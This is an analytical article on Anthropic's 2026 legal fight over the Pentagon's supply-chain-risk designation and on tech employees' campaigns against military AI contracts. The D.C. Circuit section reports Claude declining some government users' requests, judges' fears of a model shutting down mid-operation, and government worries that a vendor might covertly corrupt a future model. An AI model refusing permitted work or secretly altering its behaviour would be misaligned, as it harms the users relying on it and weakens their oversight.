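Anthropic is the only large AI company known to have refused the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use". The government responded with penalties that went far beyond ending a contract. Anthropic challenged them in two federal courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

### From partner to ultimatum

The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for about two years before it objected to them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department's security agency gave Anthropic its Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the limits were in force. The agreement worth up to $200 million followed in July 2025. In August, the GSA arranged to offer Claude to all three branches of government.

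That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

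The emails between Amodei and Michael stayed polite, but the dispute became public. Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democracies. Newspapers reported on the talks, citing unnamed sources, and both men complained about the coverage.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and said nothing about its models being unsafe. But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

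The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. It is uncertain whether the act would have worked here, because the Pentagon already had Claude and wanted different contract terms more than faster delivery. Under Commerce Department rules, a supplier can generally reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, but the government never tested the point.

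The two threats are only partly compatible. One implies that Claude is essential to national security, and the other that it is a danger. Both can be true, because depending on a product is most worrying when the buyer doubts its supplier. But the government later said it feared that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future model, and forcing an unwilling company to keep supplying models would have made that risk worse.

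### The refusal and the penalties

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help.

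A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Read literally, the ban would have stopped a firm that makes army boots from using Claude to answer customer emails.

Michael finished a four-page risk memorandum setting out the formal reasons on Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's announcement. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

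Civilian agencies had already begun to comply with Trump's order. The Treasury stopped using Claude, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. One of Anthropic's commercial partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic about the penalties.

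### Two laws on supply chain risk

Lawfare explained that Anthropic had to bring two cases because Hegseth had used two statutes. Anthropic filed both on 9 March. Both statutes let the Pentagon exclude a supplier, including one that works only through other contractors, but they define the risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence act for fiscal 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
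| Whose conduct creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Purpose or effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system's function | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the product's function |
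| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | In advance, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| Court | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Under either law, the Pentagon must determine that excluding a supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Neither law lets the Pentagon forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with that supplier.

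### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California suspended the penalties on 26 March with an *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. On 27 August she decided almost every claim in Anthropic's favour.

Lin's main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. A company claiming retaliation has to show that the penalty would deter an ordinary speaker and that protected speech was a substantial motive for imposing it. The government can then avoid liability by showing that it would have imposed the same penalty without the speech.

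The government argued that negotiating a contract is not speech, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin disagreed, relying largely on what officials had said. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael had written that the risk grew because Anthropic dealt with the press in an "increasingly hostile manner". Nobody at the Pentagon had called the company a supply chain risk until the dispute was public.

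The long history of the limits is weaker evidence of retaliation, because the Pentagon changed its contracting policy in January 2026 and could have had a genuine new objection to old terms. That change would explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not a ban at civilian agencies or a boycott by every defence contractor. The government conceded that no statute authorised the boycott.

Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by penalising it without first letting it respond. An earlier hearing could have corrected Michael's claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. The claim was mistaken, and government lawyers later dropped it.

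Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert acts by an adversary, so a supplier that openly states its terms and insists on them does not meet that definition. She added that the Pentagon had other ways to remove Claude, with Anthropic's help if it wanted.

The Pentagon had also failed to follow the required procedure. It recorded no discussion of less intrusive measures, and the six identical letters it sent to congressional committees did not discuss them. Its own rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating with the company he was assessing. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

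Lin rejected one of Anthropic's arguments, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude. She thought the company had not shown that he clearly lacked the authority. Her ruling protected Anthropic from punishment, but it left the Pentagon free to end its contracts lawfully and buy from someone else instead of accepting Anthropic's terms.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

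Anthropic's challenge to its exclusion under section 4713 went worse from the start. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military AI purchases during a war.

The three judges were already divided at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Gregory Katsas thought Claude "might not work in ways the government wants" and that Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Karen LeCraft Henderson sharply criticised Hegseth's decision.

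On 25 September Katsas and Rao upheld the exclusion, with Henderson dissenting. The central question was whether Anthropic might "manipulate" Claude to "deny" its function. The majority defined "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

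Under those definitions, the majority reasoned that Anthropic controls Claude's design by training it. That training makes Claude decline some tasks, and the D.C. Circuit noted that Claude had declined government users' requests more than once. Anthropic might therefore train a future version to decline a task the Pentagon wanted. Anthropic's motives made no difference, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

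Anthropic replied that it has no "kill switch" for models already on the Pentagon's systems. Katsas accepted that future versions were the real issue, since the Pentagon could not use models that "remain trapped in amber". The argument has some force, because a military that never updates its model will fall behind. But the Pentagon tests each new version before installing it, so a change in what Claude refuses might not surprise it. Katsas was still concerned about the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down and making an operation fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

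Henderson read the same definition much more narrowly. She argued that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, Congress meant the statute to cover deceptive, intentionally subversive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

The text partly supports each side. Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 law where the older one has "an adversary", and it put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs, which supports Katsas. But every software company controls how its product works, and almost every product is designed not to do certain things. A drone maker that programs its aircraft to stay away from airports would be "manipulating" them to "deny" a function. If the definition covers that company too, it excludes hardly any suppliers.

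Most of the limits on the law would then have to come from its other requirements, but these did little to limit it here. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid a detailed inquiry into how each contractor used Claude. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

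The majority's reasoning gives vendors a reason not to build safeguards that enforce their bans. Trained refusals and filters could stop a forbidden use, which a contract clause cannot do by itself, but they are also the best evidence that the vendor can "manipulate" its product. OpenAI says it has full discretion over the filters on its Pentagon system, so the definition could cover OpenAI as well. The Pentagon agreed to that arrangement and would presumably not call it a risk today, but it could reconsider if OpenAI blocked something it wanted.

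### How both rulings can stand

The two courts judged different actions under different laws. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252, but those conclusions did not control a case under section 4713. Congress also gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority over section 4713 exclusions, so Lin could not have cancelled this one.

Lin's ruling removes the section 3252 designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. MeriTalk described the same division in April, after the two courts' first decisions, when Anthropic could work with other agencies and defence contractors could use Claude for their other customers.

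The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Both courts considered Michael's memorandum and decisions that Hegseth made on the same day. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the penalties. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supports AI regulation.

The courts differed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin also reviewed the boycott and the ban at civilian agencies, which a disagreement over military contract terms could not justify. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from military systems, which follows much more naturally from such a disagreement. But Lin also found retaliation in the formal section 3252 designation, which had a very similar effect to the exclusion the D.C. Circuit upheld.

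The courts also disagreed about the lack of warning. The D.C. Circuit called any error harmless, because the Pentagon sent its supporting material on 19 March, considered Anthropic's reply and rejected it on 3 June. The rejection shows that Hegseth did not change his mind after hearing from the company. It is weaker evidence of what he would have decided if he had heard from it first, since by June he had already told the public that his decision was final.

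On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's ruling. The Pentagon declined to comment. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argues that the full court will probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases. But three cases are a small sample, and courts of appeals rarely grant such requests.

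The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April, but did not ask for an emergency order to suspend it. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. An appeal against the August ruling would also go to the Ninth Circuit. WIRED, as cited by Bot Mutiny, expected both disputes could continue for years.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon has stopped using Claude entirely. The 180 days it had allowed for removal ended at the start of September. But on 25 September, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the ruling let the Pentagon "continue to remove" Anthropic's models from its systems.

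### The buyer's case

The Pentagon is free to buy whichever model it likes, and it has good reason to prefer one whose maker does not claim a say in how it is used. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But it argues that the company cannot reasonably expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

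Declining to renew Anthropic's own agreement would not have solved this problem, because Claude was also part of other companies' products and could have stayed in them. A commander might then depend on a model whose terms the Pentagon had rejected, perhaps without knowing it was there. An exclusion that covers subcontractors prevents this. The government made this argument to Lin, who replied that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned it and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict the use of barred subcontractors.

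The Pentagon could also have required every contractor to supply only models licensed for any lawful use, and given them time to replace those that were not. Claude would not have qualified under Anthropic's terms, and neither would any other model with similar restrictions. Contractors would have known how to comply. Anthropic would still have lost the Pentagon's business, but the government would not have labelled it a threat to national security or interfered with its other customers.

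The Pentagon's behaviour also fits poorly with an urgent risk. It skipped advance notice, saying it had to act quickly, yet Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Some transition was sensible because a military cannot replace a model overnight, but six months of continued use suggests that Claude was safe enough to keep running in the meantime.

### What a refusal costs

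Anthropic stood to lose much more than a sale, which any supplier can fairly lose if the customer dislikes its terms. It estimated that the full set of penalties would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the threatened loss was at least ten times the maximum value of the July 2025 agreement.

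This is the company's own estimate, and Lin's injunction stopped most of the penalties before anyone could test the estimate. The government pointed to news reports of Anthropic's growing revenue in April and June. Lin gave these reports little weight because the injunction was already in force. A smaller vendor might not have survived until a court stepped in, or been able to pay for two lawsuits.

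Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic makes a similar argument in its petition. The risk extends beyond AI, because contractors routinely negotiate over how the government may use what they sell.

The case could also hurt the Pentagon by discouraging vendors from disclosing their models' limits. Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without a human decision, which is information a military should want from a model's maker. A vendor with similar doubts may now keep them out of its contract and perhaps its emails. It could still warn the Pentagon and then sign, since the D.C. Circuit approved a penalty for refusing a term, not for giving a warning. But Michael's memorandum counted Anthropic's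 public statements against the company, so a cautious lawyer might advise saying less.

The penalties' effect on rivals is hard to measure. OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal within hours of them, Google signed in April, and the Pentagon announced a wider group of suppliers on 1 May. Others that had accepted its terms by then included xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. Most of these deals became public after the government had punished Anthropic, so the penalties may have frightened other companies into signing. But xAI had reportedly agreed to all lawful uses in classified systems a few days before the penalties, and the others could also have signed for the money or because they agreed with the Pentagon. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February, before the penalties, that other vendors had "never raised" such concerns, which, if true, means some of them would have signed without a threat.

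Anthropic's refusal may have helped OpenAI get better terms. The Pentagon accepted extra wording on domestic surveillance from OpenAI in early March, when public attention to the subject peaked. That wording lets the Pentagon interpret the limit, which may be why the Pentagon found it easier to accept than Anthropic's.

Anthropic kept its two limits, but the Pentagon now has several suppliers that do not insist on them. Anthropic's refusal prevents the military from using future versions of Claude for the forbidden purposes only to the extent that it prevents the military from using them at all.

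### Mythos

The government remained interested in Anthropic after the penalties. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April, nine days after the D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon's exclusion stand, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on the model. The company described the talks as "productive and constructive".

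News reports from about the same time said that NASA and the NSA had begun deploying Mythos, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it. Lin treated this as further evidence against the official explanation, since a government that feared sabotage would be unlikely to involve the company it suspected in sensitive work. The government gave her no evidence to explain the inconsistency.

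One possible explanation is that an agency can test a tool for finding software flaws in an isolated system, where a refusal does little harm, while a refusal during a battle might lead to deaths. Another is that officials disagreed about Anthropic. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, whose own exclusion of Anthropic was in force at the time.

Mythos shows how much a vendor's bargaining power depends on selling something its customer cannot get elsewhere. The Pentagon could replace Claude for most purposes once other companies had models on its classified networks. If Mythos was better at finding security flaws than anything Anthropic's rivals sold, agencies had a reason to overlook the dispute. President Trump's June memorandum allows waivers in such cases. It is unclear whether the NSA accepted Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans to use the model.

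## Employee campaigns and company withdrawals

Anthropic could bargain with the Pentagon only because Claude was hard to replace. Similarly, employees' threats to leave over military work matter only if their company would struggle to replace them.

### What employees can withhold

Employees can refuse to work on a project, strike or resign. They can also publish open letters or leak information. These don't deprive the company of engineers, but they may deter customers and recruits and make a military buyer doubt that the company will continue the work.

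Suppose ten engineers threaten to quit over a project, and replacing them would cost $10 million in recruitment and delay, or $1 million each. On money alone, the company should drop the project if it expects to earn $5 million from it, but not if it expects $500 million. When rivals are hiring, engineers can easily carry out a threat to leave, and the company will have trouble replacing them. During a wave of layoffs, the threat is much weaker. Now that the government has penalised Anthropic, a company also has to consider what might happen to it if it refuses the Pentagon.

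Secrecy weakens employees further. They cannot campaign against a contract they have not heard of, and if they hear of it only after the company has signed, they have to persuade executives to break a promise to a customer. If their work runs on a classified network, they may never learn what the military did with it.

### Project Maven

The best-known success is Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google signed an 18-month contract in September 2017, and the press revealed it the following March. Employees petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors "will ever build warfare technology" (quoted in Fortune, 2018). More than 4,000 eventually signed, and about a dozen resigned.

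On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", according to ITPro Today's *Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash*. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018), citing Gizmodo, reports that she also said the backlash had been terrible for the company. Her remarks are unusually direct evidence that a campaign changed a decision.

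The employees still got less than they had asked for. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google would keep working on Maven until March 2019 and had not promised to turn down other military AI contracts.

Google also gave up little immediate revenue. The contract was worth a few million dollars, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. But it was part of Greene's effort to win government cloud business from Amazon and Microsoft, so larger sales may have been at stake.

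The military work continued without Google. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone analysis, while Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* says Palantir did. Both could be right, since the programme had several contractors and its main product later became Palantir's Maven Smart System.

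Maven then grew far beyond the project that Google's staff had opposed. *Pentagon Formalizes Palantir Maven AI System for Military Use* reports a $480 million Army contract for a prototype in May 2024, with a ceiling since raised to $1.3 billion through 2029. The Next Web and Tom's Hardware both give $13 billion, possibly because of a misplaced decimal point. In a memorandum of 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a programme of record, which brings stable funding, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

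Every American combatant command now uses Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026) calls it the military's primary AI operating system. Google's departure may have slowed Maven in 2019, but the published accounts do not show whether it did.

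### Six campaigns compared

| Campaign | Demand | Known support | Company's response | The military work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract; never build warfare technology | Over 4,000 signatures; about a dozen resignations | Finished the contract but did not renew it | Moved to other contractors and grew |
| Microsoft, Army headsets, 2019 | Cancel the contract | Over 50 signatures at first | Refused | Continued; Anduril took it over in 2025 |
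| Google, Israeli contracts, 2024 | End Project Nimbus | Office sit-ins | Refused; fired 50 people | Continued |
| Microsoft, Israeli contracts, 2025 | End all ties with Israel's military and government | Months of protests; 20 arrests in one day | Fired some protesters; later disabled some services for one unit | Data reportedly bound for Amazon |
| Google and OpenAI joint letter, 2026 | Refuse domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing | About 1,000 signatures; at least one resignation at OpenAI | Both signed Pentagon deals; OpenAI amended its wording | Went ahead |
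| Google, classified work, April 2026 | Reject all classified work | Over 580 signatures, later about 1,000; several resignations | Signed the deal | Went ahead |

In a February 2019 letter, Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel a $479 million contract to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets, saying they had not signed up to develop weapons. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, refused, saying the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. Two years later, the Army agreed to a production deal worth up to about $22 billion. Soldiers who tested the headsets complained of headaches and nausea, and in 2025 Microsoft handed the programme to Anduril, a defence company. The product's problems are a much more likely reason for the handover than the employees' letter.

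Google's response to employee protest had hardened by 2024. In April, employees occupied offices in New York and California over Project Nimbus, the Israeli cloud contract. Google fired 50 people, according to *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* (Urwin, 2026). Pichai told staff in a memo that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics", and the Nimbus contract continued.

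At Microsoft, the group No Azure for Apartheid spent months demanding that the company cut its ties with the Israeli military. GeekWire reports that police arrested 20 people, including current and former employees, at a protest on Microsoft's campus on 20 August 2025, and that protesters occupied the office of the company's president, Brad Smith, a week later. Microsoft fired four employees over protests on its premises that month. In September it disabled the services that an Israeli intelligence unit had used for surveillance.

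The group called this "an unprecedented, but insufficient, win for our campaign". Microsoft credited the Guardian's reporting and described the protests as a distraction from its inquiry. The sequence of events gives both accounts some support. Staff protests helped bring about Microsoft's first review, but the company acted only after journalists with leaked Microsoft documents published their findings. The leak may therefore have achieved more than the protests, although the protests gave Microsoft a reason not to ignore what the documents revealed.

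### The letters of 2026

In late February 2026, as the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic approached, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked the two companies to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for "autonomously killing people without human oversight". The Decoder counted 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI early on. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* later reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. Futurism's *Open Season* subsequently put the total above 1,000, including former employees.

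TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes the signatories' claim that the government was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". If every supplier refuses, the Pentagon has no alternative, and each company loses little by refusing. But if one signs, the others lose business, and the military can still use the signer's model for the forbidden purposes. The letter was meant to show each company that its rival's staff wanted to hold out.

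But the signatories could not commit their employers to anything, and they worked at only two of the possible suppliers. xAI had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI soon made its own deal.

OpenAI changed the contract's surveillance wording a few days later, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the deal. Employees had objected, but customers were also leaving ChatGPT for Claude, so it is impossible to say how much the employees' objections contributed to the change. Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned after the amendment. According to Michigan Public (2026), Kalinowski accepted that AI has a role in national security but thought the company had announced the agreement before defining its limits well enough. Some reports called Kalinowski OpenAI's robotics chief, a description The Decoder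 (2026) later corrected.

More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. They were asking less of their employers than the letter's signatories had, because Google and OpenAI could tolerate the brief without giving up any business.

Only Google employees signed the next letter. On Monday 27 April, more than 580 of them, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, urged Pichai to reject all classified military work. They argued that because Google cannot see into the network where the work would take place, refusing it was "the only way to guarantee" that the company would not become associated with harm. The Next Web reports that a third of the signatories asked to stay anonymous for fear of retaliation. Google confirmed its deal on 28 April. According to Tom's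 Hardware, it had amended its contract the day before, so the decision was probably final before the letter arrived.

The letter later reached about 1,000 signatures. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had roughly 190,000 employees by then, up from about 85,000 in the spring of 2018. Nearly 5 per cent of the workforce had therefore signed the Maven petition, compared with about 0.5 per cent for the 2026 letter. This comparison exaggerates the fall in opposition if employees had become more afraid to sign or had not heard of the letter. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues knew of neither the letter nor the deal, because Google had not announced either internally.

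### Why the same company stopped listening

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, gave Fortune several reasons for the change. Layoffs have made technology workers easier to threaten, and companies that are moving money into AI think it may replace some engineers. Google also learned from 2018 and closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, which petition organisers would have used to find one another.

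The Pentagon's offer had also changed. In 2018 Google declined to renew one small project, and the government did not punish it. By 2026 several rivals had accepted the same terms, and Anthropic's case had shown that a company could be penalized for refusing. Google's management told staff that the company "proudly" worked with the armed forces.

The 2018 campaign left the Pentagon wary of Google. *Why I left Google DeepMind* excerpts a March 2026 New York Times report that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven under pressure from staff. The legal brief added to their concern that Google might back out again. This concern may have delayed Google's deal, which came two months after OpenAI's, but it did not prevent the deal.

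A military that worries about staff revolts can also choose suppliers whose staff are unlikely to revolt. A successful campaign would then shift military work from the objectors' company towards companies with less internal opposition.

### The few people a company cannot replace

Alex Turner, the research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind in June, reasoned that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might care a great deal about losing a few people it could not replace. Dean was the obvious candidate because he was a leader of Google's Gemini models and had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 employees signed Turner's petition asking Dean to oppose a deal with the Pentagon.

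Turner also drafted 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules to give Dean something specific to ask for. Under the rules, the chief scientist would appoint a board to review sensitive contracts. The board could advise against a deal and delay it by up to ten days. If Google overruled the board, it would have to disclose this to its AI staff in a yearly report. At lunch in March, Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead the board. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, who according to Turner never evaluated it.

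This was a weak test of the theory, because there is no public evidence that Dean ever threatened to leave. Dean left in August, more than three months after Google signed the Pentagon deal, and Turner notes that no public information links the two events. Fortune (2026) described a bruising fight over defence contracts as one of several problems at DeepMind that summer, along with delayed models and the loss of other senior people.

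Hassabis, who became DeepMind's chairman that month, has defended the value of being involved when a company makes such decisions. Turner answers that the people involved did not obtain any binding restrictions in the classified contract. A defender could say that the terms would have been worse without them, which is hard to disprove, but Turner thought the terms were already close to the worst Google could have accepted.

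### A withdrawal without a campaign

On 11 February 2026, two months before it signed the classified deal, Google told the government that it was withdrawing from a $100 million Pentagon contest in which it had advanced. The contest was to build software that would turn spoken orders such as "left" into instructions for swarms of autonomous drones. Tom's Hardware reports that Google officially blamed a lack of resources, while internal records seen by Bloomberg showed that the withdrawal followed an ethics review.

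No public campaign preceded this decision, and the public did not hear of it until late April. Earlier campaigns may have influenced the review, since Google adopted its AI principles under pressure from staff in 2018. The decision may also have reflected a lack of engineers, as Google said.

The case suggests that internal review works best when a project has one obvious purpose. The reviewers knew the software would command drones, but a contract for general access to Gemini gives them no specific use to examine. Google's exit kept its own engineers out of the work but did not end it, because the contest could continue with its other entrants.

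### Resignations and the union at DeepMind

Several people have left Google over its military contracts since April. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, wrote to colleagues in June that resigning had become "unavoidable" after the classified deal, TechRadar reports. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, both left DeepMind in October.

Liguori, an engineer who had joined Google DeepMind to work on routing electricity more efficiently, stopped work the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday as a one-person strike (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Liguori resigned about six months later. Neither the strike nor the resignation changed the contract.

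Employees who resign lose their leverage, and the company is left with fewer objectors. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) excerpts a BBC report in which a current DeepMind employee said that many motivated people could leave, but that Google had "a pipeline of people" early in their careers who could replace them. The replacements would know about the contracts when they joined and would presumably mind them less.

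Employees who leave may also be barred from criticizing the company. Liguori, who resigned, had a contract that forbade this for life. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), the company is now looking to change such clauses for existing staff because of Liguori's public campaign. That would not change its rules on weapons.

Other DeepMind employees in London are trying to form a union, an effort that began after Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025. In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked Google to recognise them as representatives of about 1,000 staff, Fortune reported. Google declined on 20 May but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

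The talks failed. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which cites WIRED. Google says it has acted in good faith throughout. By 1 December the staff expected a vote soon, and Steinhorn said the union would represent 1,200 people.

The organisers want Google to give up its contracts with the American and Israeli militaries, and a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Google would not have to discuss either demand if they won the ballot. The company argues that compulsory bargaining covers only pay, hours and holidays, and British law supports this unless the two sides agree to bargain over more.

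A recognised union could still make a strike easier to organise. Liguori told Steinhorn that systems such as Gemini need constant maintenance and that their owners "cannot afford strikes". British law protects strikers only if the dispute is mainly about employment matters such as working conditions or the allocation of work. A strike for the right to refuse military projects would be more likely to qualify than one demanding that Google cancel a contract with the Pentagon. Google could also grant the right to refuse more easily, because it could give the work to someone else.

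The protests of early 2026 have not visibly slowed the growth of military work at OpenAI. In November the company hired Dan Driscoll, who had stepped down as Secretary of the Army two months earlier. *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the appointment as part of a trend towards defence projects.

### Whether campaigns work

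Of the six campaigns in the table, only the one against Maven ended a company's involvement in an entire military project. The Microsoft protests contributed to a partial withdrawal from one customer. Campaigns have had slightly more success with written rules, such as Google's 2018 principles and OpenAI's tighter wording on surveillance. But management can change principles as easily as it adopted them, and the Pentagon interprets OpenAI's wording.

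None of the six cases is known to have prevented the military activity that employees objected to. Maven expanded under other contractors, and Israeli intelligence reportedly planned to move its recordings to Amazon. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon named eight companies in its agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). If employee protests led one to withdraw, the Pentagon could still use the other seven.

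These six cases are a biased sample, and a success rate calculated from them is probably too high. People remember Maven because the employees won, and newspapers cover protests that end in arrests. Quiet failures get less attention. For example, TIME reported in 2024 that nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, and the letter had little visible effect. Many other objections must have gone no further than a conversation with a manager.

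Staff pressure can also succeed without leaving a public record. Executives may turn down a project because they expect trouble from staff, in which case there is no petition to count. Google's exit from the drone contest would have remained unknown if Bloomberg had not seen the records. A proper test would require several companies to list every military project they had considered, including those they rejected early, and to provide evidence of how much internal opposition each one faced.

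What a campaign demands also affects how many colleagues will support it. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences how strongly they supported or opposed other researchers working on particular military applications. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but were much less opposed to other military work, especially logistics. The survey is only a rough guide, because it dates from 2019 and covered published researchers rather than the staff of today's AI companies. It suggests that the joint letter's two limits should attract more support than the April letter's rejection of all classified work. But a company can also more easily appear to meet the narrower demand, as Google did with the weak wording in its classified contract.

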